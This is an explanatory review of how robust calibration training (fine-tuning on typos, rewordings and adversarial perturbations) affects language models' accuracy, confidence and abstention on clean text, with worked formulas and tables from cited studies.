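# What Robust Calibration Training Costs Language Models on Clean and Harmlessly Noisy Text

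## What robust calibration training is and how its costs are measured

Robust calibration training is fine-tuning (further training of an existing language model) on misspelled, reworded or deliberately altered text. It is meant to keep the model's confidence in line with how often the model is right, even when the input is messy or hostile. Confidence here is either the probability the model computes for its answer or *verbal confidence*, a figure the model writes in its reply. Software often uses this number to decide which answers to accept and which to pass to a person. On text that nobody has tampered with, the training can make the model less accurate, underconfident, or prone to refusing people whose spelling or grammar is merely irregular, including non-native writers.

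A hurried user might type the question "What is the capital of Australia?" as "waht is teh captial of austrailia". Someone trying to mislead the model might write "Sydney being the seat of government, what is the capital of Australia?" The right answer to all three versions is Canberra. If a well-calibrated model gets 95% of such questions right when they are clean, its confidence on them is about 95%. Typos should lower its confidence only if they lower its accuracy, so if accuracy falls to 92%, confidence should too. If the false premise reduces accuracy to 60%, confidence should also drop to about 60%. A better model would reject the premise and keep both figures at 95%, but a model is well calibrated as long as its confidence matches its accuracy.

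Typos can cause both low-confidence and high-confidence errors. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom and Weigang, 2026) studied Laya, a small open model that picks one of several options supplied by the calling software and returns a probability for each. Laya classified the request "open temperature" as a weather query with a probability of 0.9993. When one letter was missing ("open temprature"), it chose to play music, with a probability of 0.33. Two typos in a Portuguese request to delete a list led it to choose brightening the lights, with a probability of 0.90. A program that rejects low-confidence decisions would catch the first error but execute the second.

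### Calibration, its usual measure and the signed gap

A model is calibrated when the answers it gives at confidence *c* are right a share *c* of the time, for every level of *c*:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c$$

Calibration is a property of groups of answers. A well-calibrated model that gives a hundred answers with 90% confidence should get about ten wrong, so one wrong answer is no evidence of miscalibration, but thirty would be.

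The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The tester sorts *n* answers into *B* groups by confidence, takes the absolute difference between accuracy and mean confidence in each group, and averages these differences, weighting each group by its size *n<sub>b</sub>*:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|$$

The ECE depends somewhat on how the answers are grouped. Brom and Weigang use 15 groups and warn that groups with few answers raise the ECE. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) uses ten and adds an eleventh for answers at exactly 100% confidence. Small differences in ECE between papers therefore mean little.

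The absolute value in the formula removes the direction of the error, and for the costs of robust training the direction is half the matter. The signed gap restores it:

$$\text{signed gap} = \text{mean confidence} - \text{accuracy}$$

The gap is positive when a model is overconfident and negative when it is underconfident. The table shows three imaginary models that each answer 1,000 questions and get 800 right. The last column shows the result if the software accepts only answers with at least 80% confidence.

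| Model | First 500 questions: confidence, accuracy | Other 500 questions: confidence, accuracy | ECE | Signed gap | Answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95%, 85% | 85%, 75% | 0.10 | +0.10 | 1,000, of which 200 wrong |
| B | 75%, 85% | 65%, 75% | 0.10 | −0.10 | none |
| C | 95%, 85% | 65%, 75% | 0.10 | 0 | 500, of which 75 wrong |

All three have the same expected calibration error (ECE), but in use A lets 200 errors through, while B withholds 800 correct answers. A training method that turned A into B would not change the reported ECE.

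The signed gap is unreliable on its own because opposite errors can cancel, as they do in model C, whose gap of zero looks like perfect calibration. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) recommends using a signed error beside the ECE for this reason. *V-ECE* (2026) shows that a calibration error is the sum of an overconfident part and an underconfident part. The signed gap is the first part minus the second, so both parts can be calculated from the two figures. For model C, each part is 0.05. The sign convention varies between papers, and *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) defines the signed error as accuracy minus confidence, which makes underconfidence positive.

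Even without robust training, current models are overconfident on some questions and underconfident on others. Michael and colleagues put six sets of questions to eleven models and found a mean confidence of 88% against an accuracy of 79%, a signed gap of +9 points. In one test, the models guessed a person's age at death and estimated the chance that the guess was within a given distance of the truth. For a guess within one year, the models gave a 34.2% chance, and the true chance was 9.6%. For a guess within 20 years, they gave 80.5%, and the true chance was 92.0%. Models are therefore already underconfident on easy questions. Clean text is often the easy part of a test, so a negative gap on it does not show that robust training caused the underconfidence.

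A confidence score can have an ECE and a signed gap of zero and still be useless. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated questions of varying difficulty on which half of the answers were right. A rule that gave every answer 50% confidence had a perfect ECE but did not separate right answers from wrong ones. They also require confidence to hold steady when a rewording leaves the answer the same, and to change when the answer's meaning changes. Most of the ten methods they tested did well on the first requirement and poorly on the second.

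### The training loss

A training loss is the number that training tries to make small. Most methods of robust calibration training fit one template. Write *x* for a clean input, *x′* for its perturbed copy, *y* for the right answer and *p* for the model's output probabilities:

$$L = \lambda_1 L_{\text{task}}(x, y) + \lambda_2 L_{\text{task}}(x', y) + \lambda_3\, D\bigl(p(\cdot \mid x),\, p(\cdot \mid x')\bigr) + \lambda_4 L_{\text{conf}}$$

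The first term trains the model to put its probability on the right answer for clean text, and the second does the same for the perturbed copy. The third, the consistency loss, penalizes the distance *D* between the two sets of output probabilities. The optional fourth term adjusts confidence directly, usually by lowering it where the model's answers are unstable. The weights λ set how much each term counts, and setting a weight to zero removes its term.

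The first three terms come from *Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning for Robust Language Models* (Qiang, Nandi and colleagues, 2024), which trained models to interpret requests to voice assistants. The paper measures distance with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions with the midpoint between them and averages the results. Suppose a model gives the right one of two options a probability of 95% on clean text and 60% on the misspelled copy. The divergence is then about 0.10 (in natural-log units). It falls to zero if both figures become 95% or if both become 60%. The consistency loss is therefore the same in both cases, and only the task terms push the model towards the first.

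Qiang and colleagues evaluated their method on its answers, not its confidence. On average, it recovered 59% of the performance lost to perturbations in recognising what a user wanted. It is unclear how much of such a gain comes from the consistency loss itself. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, tested the same loss on four models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, using varied phrasings of the instructions as the perturbation. Training on varied phrasings alone cut the divergence between outputs two- to fivefold on validation data. Adding the explicit penalty helped little, and its advantage disappeared on new kinds of task. They also evaluated answers rather than calibration, so it is only an inference that the second term of the loss, training on perturbed text, would account for most of the effect on confidence too.

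There is some direct evidence that consistency training changes calibration. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) describes training guard models, which screen text for unsafe content, to give the same verdict on paraphrases of the same reply. Their ECE fell by up to 40%, although the training did not target calibration. ECE does not show whether the models became less overconfident, less underconfident or both.

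For the fourth term, *Sensitivity-Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) proposes a penalty that applies when perturbation shifts the output more than the spread of the model's probabilities would warrant. Making the model either steadier or less certain can remove the penalty. It does not penalize a model for being far too cautious, so in a loss of this kind the task terms alone must keep confidence from falling too low.

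Another method changes the training target instead of adding a term to the loss. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2019) trained image classifiers to spread their probability more evenly over all classes as the perturbation grew, until every class got an equal share at the maximum size. Half of each training batch stayed clean and kept its ordinary labels. The aim was to make attacked images easy to reject, which differs from calibration because a calibrated classifier that still recognises an attacked image should remain confident about it.

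### Random and worst-case perturbations

A perturbation here is a change to an input's wording, spelling or form that is meant to leave the right answer unchanged. This condition can be hard to meet. Qiang and colleagues include oronyms, phrases that sound alike but differ in meaning, because speech recognition confuses them. Swapping one for another changes what the words mean, but the label stays the same because the speaker's intention hasn't changed. If a perturbation does change the right answer, the second term of the loss trains the model on a wrong label, and lower confidence would be the correct response.

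How the trainer chooses *x′* matters as much as the loss. With random perturbations, the trainer draws changes from some distribution, such as a keyboard slip in one word out of ten, and training lowers the average loss over those draws. With worst-case perturbations, a search looks through all allowed changes for the one that hurts the model most, and training lowers the loss on that one:

$$\text{random: } \min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x'}\bigl[L_{\text{task}}(x', y)\bigr] \qquad\qquad \text{worst-case: } \min_\theta\ \max_{x'}\, L_{\text{task}}(x', y)$$

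Here θ stands for the model's parameters. Letters and words do not vary continuously, so many methods run the search on the numerical vectors that represent words inside the model, as *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains in its survey of robust training. Other methods try actual edits one at a time.

The two kinds of change differ greatly in force. Brom and Weigang put random typos into 10% of the words of Portuguese requests, and the accuracy of a Laya model fine-tuned on clean text fell from 97.3% to 94.4%. They then let a search pick the typos. A single chosen typo changed the model's decision on 27.5% of 200 requests, and three changed it on 77.5%. Among the decisions that the search overturned, the median confidence before the attack had been 0.9999. (The first figures count right answers and the second count changed decisions, so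 the comparison is rough, but the difference is far too large for that to explain it.)

Benign noise is typos, learner grammar, dialect or missing punctuation with no intent to mislead. It is much closer to random noise, but not identical to it. A learner's errors follow patterns from their first language, while a program that swaps neighbouring keys produces errors that don't match any particular person's. A test on synthetic typos is therefore indirect evidence about real writers.

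### The three costs and the matched control

Each cost is a difference between a model that has had robust training and a matched control, which starts from the same model and goes through the same training without perturbed inputs.

- The accuracy cost is the control's accuracy on clean text minus the robust model's.
- The confidence cost is the robust model's signed gap on clean text minus the control's. A negative figure means that the training pushed the model towards underconfidence.
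- The abstention cost is the share of answerable inputs with benign noise on which the robust model abstains, minus the same share for the control. An input is answerable if a careful reader could still tell what it asks and give the right answer.

Suppose the control model answers 90% of clean questions correctly with a mean confidence of 93%, and the robust model answers 89% correctly with a mean confidence of 85%. Accuracy falls by one point, while the signed gap between confidence and accuracy goes from +3 to −4, a shift of seven points towards underconfidence. If the control is overconfident in every confidence bin and the robust model is underconfident in every bin, ECE rises only from 0.03 to 0.04, so calibration would look almost unchanged in a paper that reported only ECE.

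To measure the third cost, both models must use the same rule for when to abstain. A stricter measure counts only the abstentions in which the withheld answer was right. Brom and Weigang treat these as a separate type of error, in which a person reviews an answer the model had already got right.

The control matters because fine-tuning of any kind changes a model a great deal. On clean Portuguese requests, ordinary fine-tuning raised Laya's accuracy from 73.1% to 97.3% and lowered its ECE from 0.110 to 0.018. Comparing a noise-trained Laya with the released one would therefore show a large gain, which would hide a loss of a point or two from the noise. The figures for guard models have this weakness because they compare the trained models with the same models before training. *NOVA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) partly avoids it. It trains models to state suitable confidence when a search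 system returns unreliable passages, and compares them with both the untrained model and one fine-tuned on answer labels alone.

Models being compared also need the same amount of training. Adding a perturbed copy of every example doubles the data, and a model may improve because it trained for longer. Sadrieh and Štefánik gave their single-phrasing model as many training steps as the others, and it still did worse, so extra steps do not explain the benefit of varied phrasings. Brom and Weigang kept the number of examples fixed and added a random typing error to half of them. They also trained each version three times from different random starting points, because two runs of the same recipe can differ by as much as the drop in performance being measured.

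Even a good comparison seldom shows a difference of exactly zero, so before anyone sees the results, testers set a non-inferiority margin, a limit below which they treat a loss as small enough to ignore. They then compute a 95% interval for the loss and call the new method non-inferior if the whole interval lies below the margin. With a margin of 2 points, an interval of 0.4 to 1.2 points passes, although the loss is almost certainly real. An interval of −0.5 to 3.1 points fails because it extends past the margin, even though it contains zero. Papers most often go wrong in the second case, by reading "no significant difference" as "no difference" when the test was too small to tell.

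Brom and Weigang used a non-inferiority margin of 2 points for their noise-trained model. On clean Portuguese text it was 0.3 points more accurate than its control, with an interval from 0.1 points worse to 0.8 points better, so it passed. They based the margin on how small a difference 2,000 test items could resolve, not on how much harm an error does, and they advise a smaller margin where wrong actions have serious consequences. A 2-point margin would allow a model that is right 97% of the time to fall to 95%, which means two thirds more errors. The margin also covers only accuracy. A model can be non-inferior in accuracy and still have become so underconfident that the software in front of it turns users away. Ruling that out would require a second margin, for the signed gap.

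## Why training against worst-case changes can lower accuracy on clean text

Training against worst-case changes is harder than ordinary training because the model has to be right about each training text and every allowed variant of it. Image classifiers trained this way consistently lose accuracy on clean images. Results for text models are more mixed. Small models trained against word substitutions in 2019 lost four to eight points of clean accuracy, but later models that were pretrained (first trained on large amounts of general text) often lost none. Nearly all of this work measured accuracy, so it provides only indirect evidence about confidence.

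### Natural error and boundary error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a classifier's errors under attack into two parts. Natural error is the share of clean inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that some allowed change would turn into a mistake. Such inputs lie close to the decision boundary, where the classifier switches from one answer to another. The sum is the robust error, the share of inputs on which an attacker can obtain a wrong answer:

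$$R_{\text{robust}} = R_{\text{natural}} + R_{\text{boundary}}$$

Suppose a classifier misjudges 10 of 100 film reviews, and a word swap could flip 25 of the 90 that it judges correctly. Its natural error is 10%, its boundary error is 25%, and its robust error is the sum, 35%. Robust error is this sum for every classifier, so the equation doesn't imply a trade-off. Training might eliminate the boundary error without changing the natural error. There is a trade-off only if lowering one of the two necessarily raises the other.

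Zhang and colleagues constructed an example in which training against worst-case changes lowers accuracy on clean inputs. The inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, divided into stripes whose correct answers alternate between negative and positive. Each stripe is as wide as the largest change an attacker can make. If that is 0.1, numbers from 0 to 0.1 are negative, numbers from 0.1 to 0.2 are positive, and so on. A classifier that learns all the stripes makes no mistakes on clean inputs, but an attacker can always flip its output because every input is within 0.1 of a stripe with the opposite answer. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, with or without an attack.

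| Classifier | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns every stripe | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Always answers "positive" | 50% | 0% | 50% |

The result depends on how large the allowed change is. If the stripes stay 0.1 wide but an attacker can move a number by only 0.02, the accurate classifier is vulnerable only near the nine borders between stripes. Its robust error is then 36%, and it beats the constant classifier on both measures. The original example is also unusual because moving a number from 0.15 to 0.22 changes the right answer. A classifier should change its output in that case, but robust error counts the change as a failure.

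The training method in the same paper, TRADES, puts the two errors into one loss with an adjustable weight *w* (the paper writes it as 1/λ):

$$L = L_{\text{task}}(x, y) + w \max_{x'} D\bigl(p(\cdot \mid x),\, p(\cdot \mid x')\bigr)$$

This objective drops the earlier template's task term for the perturbed copy and applies the consistency loss to the worst copy a search can find. The remaining task term lowers error on clean inputs, while the consistency loss pushes the decision boundary away from the training inputs. In the striped example, raising the weight on the consistency loss from near zero to a very large value changes the result from the accurate classifier to the constant one.

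The same trade-off appears in real data, but it is milder. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, raising the weight from 0.1 to 5 cut clean accuracy from 91.31% to 81.72% and raised accuracy under attack from 26.53% to 50.64%. Natural error therefore rose by 9.6 points while boundary error fell by 33.7. Up to a weight of 1, accuracy under attack rose by about four points for each point of clean accuracy lost, but beyond that it rose by only about one. On handwritten digits, an easier task, clean accuracy fell by a quarter of a point over the whole range of weights.

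Image classifiers trained on worst-case perturbations (adversarially trained) still lose accuracy on clean images. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared all 186 such models in the public collection RobustBench with ordinary ones, and every one had lower clean accuracy. Even the ten most robust models trailed the best ordinary model by 6 to 21 points, depending on the benchmark track. Differences in design or training data may explain part of the gap, because the best ordinary model is not a matched control.

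Some of the loss in clean accuracy may be avoidable. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) weakened the training perturbations only for images that were already close to a decision boundary. This hardly changed robustness, and a suitable reduction improved clean accuracy. But their full method reached only 83.69% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, compared with 82.92% for standard adversarial training of the same network.

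### Three causes of lost accuracy

Accuracy on clean text can fall when a perturbation changes the right answer, as in the striped example. For images, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, rely on limits that keep changes too small to alter the true label. Word changes have no comparable scale. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, considered treating all interchangeable words as one word. They linked each word to its nearest neighbours, then to its neighbours' neighbours, and so on. Of 50,000 words, 19,122 fell into one group that included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". A model that ignored every swap within that group could not tell praise from complaint, so Jia and colleagues allowed only direct neighbours of the original word.

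More data does not help here, because the additional examples would get wrong labels in the same way. It also does not help when a perturbation preserves the right answer but removes evidence for it. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) reviews work that attributes the trade-off to features that predict the answer well but that small changes can flip. For example, a reviewer who writes "superb" instead of "decent" gives a useful clue. If an attacker may swap the two words freely, a robust model has to ignore that clue in clean reviews too.

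Accuracy can also fall because the model has too little data or capacity. A classifier that is both accurate and robust may exist, but its decision boundary may be too complex for the model to represent or to learn from the available examples. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) cites an argument by Nakkiran that the loss of accuracy comes from choosing among classifiers that are too simple. The same paper builds on a proof that, as the allowed change shrinks towards zero, adversarial training approaches a classifier with the highest possible clean accuracy. The proof applies to ideal classifiers, not networks trained on limited data, but in both the proof and the striped example, the effect on accuracy depends on the size of the allowed change.

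If clean accuracy falls because there is too little training data, more data could fix it, and the extra examples don't need labels. The consistency loss in TRADES compares two of the model's outputs, so it doesn't require a correct answer. Wang and colleagues analysed a simple mathematical model in which each class forms a bell-shaped cloud in *d* dimensions. In that model, a number of unlabelled examples that grows with √*d* can close the gap between the lower bounds on ordinary and robust error. In practice, Croce and colleagues report that extra data gives image models a clear advantage in both clean and robust accuracy. If the cause is too little capacity, the solution is a larger model. Accuracy on the training data helps distinguish the two causes, because a model that can't fit its existing examples is unlikely to benefit from more.

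The remaining cause arises in *certified training*, which aims to guarantee that no allowed change can alter the answer. Jia and colleagues could not test every change, because the median review in their data had 10<sup>31</sup> possible variants, so they used interval bound propagation. For each coordinate of a word's vector, this method takes the lowest and highest values among the permitted substitutes. It then carries these ranges through the network layer by layer to obtain an upper bound on the loss. Training lowers a weighted mix of that bound and the ordinary loss.

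The bound can be far too pessimistic, because it is computed from a separate range for each value, without accounting for how the values depend on each other. Suppose two values inside the network are both equal to *x*, which lies between 0 and 1. Their difference is always zero, but subtracting one range from the other gives anything from −1 to 1. This error builds up over many layers. Training then suppresses the model's responses to guard against losses that no actual text could cause.

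More data doesn't remove that slack, so the method itself has to change. All recent leading certified methods are still built on interval bounds, according to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026). *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) describes newer variants that reduce the excess caution by using smaller ranges or adding ordinary attacks to the loss. It also notes that tighter bounds don't necessarily train better models, so slack can't be the whole explanation for the lower accuracy.

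### Word substitutions in small models

Jia and colleagues applied certified training to two tasks: judging whether IMDB film reviews are positive, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither (the SNLI dataset). Each word could be replaced with any of up to eight neighbours. The table gives their results for one type of network on each task. "Under attack" means accuracy after a search for harmful substitutions.

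| Task and training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB, ordinary | 89% | 8% |
| IMDB, certified | 81% | 75% |
| SNLI, ordinary | 83% | 41% |
| SNLI, certified | 79% | 75% |

The protection was large, and so was the price. On IMDB, errors on clean reviews rose from 11% to 19%.

A shortage of reviews does not explain most of that loss. The certified IMDB model reached only 86% on its own training data, so even if more data had raised its test accuracy to that level, it would still have been three points below the ordinary model's test accuracy. This underfitting persisted when Jia and colleagues made the network deeper or wider. They suggest noise from the many substitutions, poor optimisation and loose bounds as possible reasons, but did not test them separately. Changed meanings may also have contributed. The test allowed a substitution only if a language model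 rated it plausible in its sentence, but training dropped that filter and included neighbours that did not fit.

Jia and colleagues looked at reviews that a model classified correctly before the attack altered them but incorrectly afterward. On the clean versions, the ordinary model had more than 70% confidence in the right answer in 92% of these cases, compared with only 14% for the certified model. After certified training, low confidence on clean text was therefore a much better warning that the attack could change the model's answer. The researchers did not measure whether that confidence matched the model's accuracy.

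These were small networks built on fixed word vectors rather than a pretrained language model, so their drops in accuracy are a poor guide to how much accuracy a current model would lose.

### Pretrained models and changes to embeddings

Training can perturb embeddings, the numerical vectors that represent tokens (words or pieces of words) inside a model, instead of replacing words. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that searching over words is a hard combinatorial problem. With embeddings, the gradient of the loss directly gives the small change that increases the loss most.

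In *ROAST*, Kim, Mao and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 2019 pretrained model RoBERTa-large to classify the sentiment of film-review sentences in the SST-2 dataset. Ordinary fine-tuning gave a clean accuracy of 96.29%, and adding embedding perturbation gave 96.48%. Their method, ROAST, combines the perturbation with selective updates, which mostly change the parameters that matter for the task and so preserve more of what the model learned in pretraining. ROAST reached 96.87%. These are averages of three runs on 872 test sentences, so the improvements amount to about two and five sentences, which is better evidence that accuracy did not fall than that it rose.

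Clean accuracy held up across models. Kim and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning with embedding perturbation in six pretrained models on two tasks, and in a seventh, GPT2-large, on one. Embedding perturbation gave lower clean accuracy in three of the 13 comparisons, never by more than 0.07 points.

Replacing actual words or tokens had a different effect. In *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) compared both approaches in BERT, an earlier pretrained model, on IMDB and on a set of shorter film reviews (MR). The ranges in the table cover the several methods they tried for each approach.

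| Study and test data | Ordinary fine-tuning | Word or token substitution | Embedding perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, SST-2 | 96.29% | 95.83% | 96.48% |
| Altinisik and colleagues, IMDB | 93.49% | 92.59–92.70% | 93.24–93.80% |
| Altinisik and colleagues, MR | 85.27% | 83.58–84.61% | 86.49–86.59% |

Training on substitutions lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 1.7 points. The drop was larger on clean text from other datasets. Models trained on MR classified Yelp reviews with 87.06% accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning, but only 80.41% to 83.62% after training on substitutions. Of the two embedding methods, one reached 88.16% on Yelp and the other 81.80%, so good results on text from the training dataset did not always carry over.

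Altinisik and colleagues attribute the loss in accuracy to substitutions that change a review's meaning but keep its label. As evidence, they cite back-translation, which rewrites a text by translating it into another language and back, using its whole context. Training on these rewrites lowered accuracy on the original test sets by at most 0.3 points. But they did not count how many substitutions changed the meaning, and the size of the perturbation could also explain the difference. Kim and colleagues favour that explanation because replacing a token moves its embedding much further than the small changes used in embedding training.

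Embedding perturbation preserved clean accuracy, but it gave much less protection against word-level attacks than substitution training, which reduced clean accuracy. Across four attacks on MR, the average success rate was 62.0% for ordinary BERT, 60.5% for the better embedding method, and 56% to 57% after substitution training. On IMDB, the embedding method made attacks slightly more successful, raising the rate from 63.8% to 66.2%.

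### Why a small perturbation can act as regularisation

Regularisation is anything in training that keeps a model from fitting chance patterns in its training data. A small embedding perturbation can have this effect because it rarely turns one word into another. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) found that perturbations could change embeddings substantially while the nearest token in the vocabulary stayed the same. The label then remains correct, and the perturbation mainly tests how abruptly the model's output changes around the original text.

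For an embedding *e* and a perturbation δ of length at most ε, the worst loss is approximately

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L_{\text{task}}(e+\delta,\, y) \approx L_{\text{task}}(e, y) + \varepsilon\,\bigl\|\nabla_e L_{\text{task}}(e, y)\bigr\|$$

The last term is the steepness of the loss around the text, multiplied by the size of the perturbation. Training on the perturbed copy therefore favours a model whose output changes gradually, which makes it harder for the model to memorise individual examples by changing its output sharply around each one.

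Altinisik and colleagues illustrate the effect with a model that has a single parameter θ and predicts *y* as θ*x*. If training also penalizes the change in output when *x* moves by δ, the best value of the parameter becomes

$$\theta = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sum_i \left(x_i^2 + \delta^2\right)}$$

Suppose the average of *x*² is 1 and ordinary training gives θ = 0.5. A perturbation of 0.1 lowers θ to 0.495, which hardly matters and may even correct for noise in the data. Increasing the perturbation to 1 lowers θ to 0.25, so the model underestimates every relationship it was meant to learn.

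Large pretrained models can benefit from regularisation because they could memorise much more than a fine-tuning set contains. In another experiment by Kim and colleagues, ordinary fine-tuning of RoBERTa-large for 100 passes through the data at a constant learning rate left clean accuracy at 93.31%, three points below their normal ten-pass recipe. Regularisation can recover accuracy lost in this way, which may offset any accuracy lost to the perturbation. By contrast, Jia and colleagues' certified model could not fit its training data, and more regularisation would only have made that worse.

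The calibration results from ROAST are less clear. The main SST-2 result is ECE averaged over 11 datasets, of which one is clean text from the training source, five come from other sources and five are adversarial. This average fell from 7.11 points with ordinary fine-tuning to 5.51 with embedding perturbation and 5.45 with ROAST, but the drop could come entirely from the harder datasets. In the appendix, ECE on clean SST-2 alone is 3.80, 3.27 and 3.50 points, respectively. Those differences are about as large as the variation between runs.

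On clean text from MNLI, a task like SNLI with more varied sources, ECE fell further, from 10.10 points to 8.87 and 7.40. ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, but some of the ordinary model's calibration error must have been underconfidence, even without training on perturbed text. The model was right 90.15% of the time, so 100% confidence in every answer would have produced only 9.85 points of overconfidence, less than its ECE of 10.10.

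## How the amount and kind of training noise affect clean accuracy

Random corruption is milder than corruption found by searching for the most harmful change, and fine-tuning on it usually reduces clean accuracy only slightly. In studies from 2026, light typing noise in the training text mostly changed clean accuracy by less than a point, with gains about as common as losses. Larger losses appeared when the corruption destroyed most of every training example or removed something the model had been using as evidence.

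A figure such as "40% noise" is ambiguous because the amount of noise depends on both the share of examples that the trainer corrupts and how much of each corrupted example the noise affects. If 40% of examples have typos in 10% of their words, only 4% of all training words contain a typo. If every example loses 40% of its words, the noise affects ten times as many words.

The share of corrupted examples also decides how much weight the training loss gives to clean text. When a trainer corrupts a share *s* of the examples, the average loss is

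$$L = (1-s)\,L_{\text{task}}(x, y) + s\,L_{\text{task}}(x', y)$$

At *s* = 1 the clean term disappears, so the model stays accurate on clean text only if what it learns from corrupted text carries over. That is likely when each sentence has one typo, and much less likely when most of each sentence is missing.

### Typing noise in a decision model

Brom and Weigang ran one of the better controlled tests, comparing a noise-trained Laya with its control and averaging the results over three training runs. This version of Laya has 322 million parameters and had to choose among five possible meanings of a request to a voice assistant. Each request in the noisy half of the training data had a randomly chosen kind of damage: keyboard typos, swapped neighbouring words, missing capitals and punctuation, missing accents, or a mixture.

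A typo rate of 10% is a small amount of noise. The typical test request has about six words, so this rate means roughly one typo in every two requests.

| Change from noise training (95% interval) | Portuguese | English |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean text | +0.3 points (−0.1 to 0.8) | +0.3 points (−0.2 to 0.8) |
| Accuracy on text with mixed noise | +1.6 points (0.7 to 2.4) | +0.8 points (0.1 to 1.5) |

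On clean text, the English result is well within the 2-point margin, like the Portuguese one, since its interval allows a loss of at most 0.2 points. Both intervals include zero, so the small gain may be due to chance.

Noise training recovered part of the accuracy lost on noisy text. In Portuguese, accuracy was 96.4% on clean text and 93.0% on text with mixed noise, a drop large enough to make confidence thresholds set on clean text unreliable. Noise training raised accuracy on the noisy text to 94.6%, recovering about half of the loss. The same program generated the training and test noise, so the gain may be smaller on errors that the program does not produce. Brom and Weigang class the whole experiment as exploratory and did not correct for the number of comparisons. This matters most for the English gain on noisy text, because its interval barely excludes zero.

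Short requests suit noise training because one or two words often determine the answer, and a typo usually leaves those words recognisable. The noise-training results cover accuracy but not confidence.

### Noisy inputs and wrong labels

Errors in the text and errors in the labels have very different effects, though discussions of noisy training data often combine them. A model trained on a positive film review with a typo still learns that similar text is positive, because the label is correct, whereas a wrong label would train it to associate the text with the wrong sentiment.

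*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) directly compares the effects of the amount and kind of training noise. It fine-tuned GPT-2 (124 million parameters), Qwen2-0.5B and Llama-2-7B on three tasks: judging whether Yelp reviews are positive, finding answers in a passage, and translating English into French. It corrupted 20%, 30% or 40% of the training data in one of three ways. Typing noise altered single characters in about 10% of the words, and grammatical noise put errors such as "a apple" or "they is" into about 15%. Label noise replaced the right answer with a wrong one and left the input unchanged. All scores come from clean test sets.

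The table gives the results at 40% noise for two of the tasks. Sentiment scores are accuracy, and question-answering scores are F1, which measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

| Task and model | Clean training | Typing noise | Grammatical noise | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, GPT-2 | 91.3 | 90.9 | 91.4 | 75.5 |
| Sentiment, Qwen2 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 94.3 | 57.7 |
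| Sentiment, Llama-2 | 94.1 | 94.1 | 93.8 | 85.1 |
| Questions, GPT-2 | 35.5 | 44.0 | 35.7 | 31.6 |
| Questions, Qwen2 | 68.0 | 69.6 | 70.6 | 49.7 |
| Questions, Llama-2 | 85.7 | 83.7 | 86.5 | 73.9 |

Wrong labels lowered Qwen2's sentiment accuracy by almost 37 points, while typos in the same share of reviews lowered it by 0.2. Across the 54 combinations of model, task, and type and amount of input noise, the score on clean text rose in 28 and fell in 26. The only drop of more than a point was Llama-2's loss of 2.0 points on question answering with 40% typing noise.

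Light input noise seems to have had no consistent effect on clean accuracy. The study suggests that typing noise can improve a model's score by making it more robust, but an even split between gains and losses is weak support for that. GPT-2's jump from 35.5 to 44.0 in question answering looks like chance variation in one run, because the same model scored about 35 with typing noise at 20% and 30%. The label results are erratic too. Llama-2's question-answering score was 52.2 with 30% wrong answers but 73.9 with 40%. When single runs vary this much, a difference of a point or two is little evidence of an effect.

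The training design probably helped. The loss covered only the model's answers, not the text it was reading, so training did not push the model to write typos. These results may not apply to training that also scores the model on predicting the noisy input.

### Heavier corruption

Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, increased the training noise until clean accuracy collapsed. They trained a very small model (4 million parameters) from scratch to continue number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, then fine-tuned copies of it on sequences in which zeros replaced a fixed share of the numbers. The targets were still the original numbers. Every fine-tuning sequence contained zeros, so the percentages here are the share of numbers replaced in each sequence, and the clean term in the loss had zero weight.

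| Share of each sequence replaced with zeros | Accuracy on clean sequences |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 99.9% |
| 50% | 99.7% |
| 70% | 92.2% |
| 90% | 60.0% |

Fine-tuning at 50% made the model much more robust with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Before fine-tuning, its accuracy fell to one half when 40% of the numbers were zeros; afterwards, it fell that far only when 90% were. Fine-tuning at 70% or 90% improved robustness less and left clean accuracy lower.

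No control had the same amount of extra training on clean sequences, but that hardly matters here because a model that starts at 99.9% has almost no room to improve.

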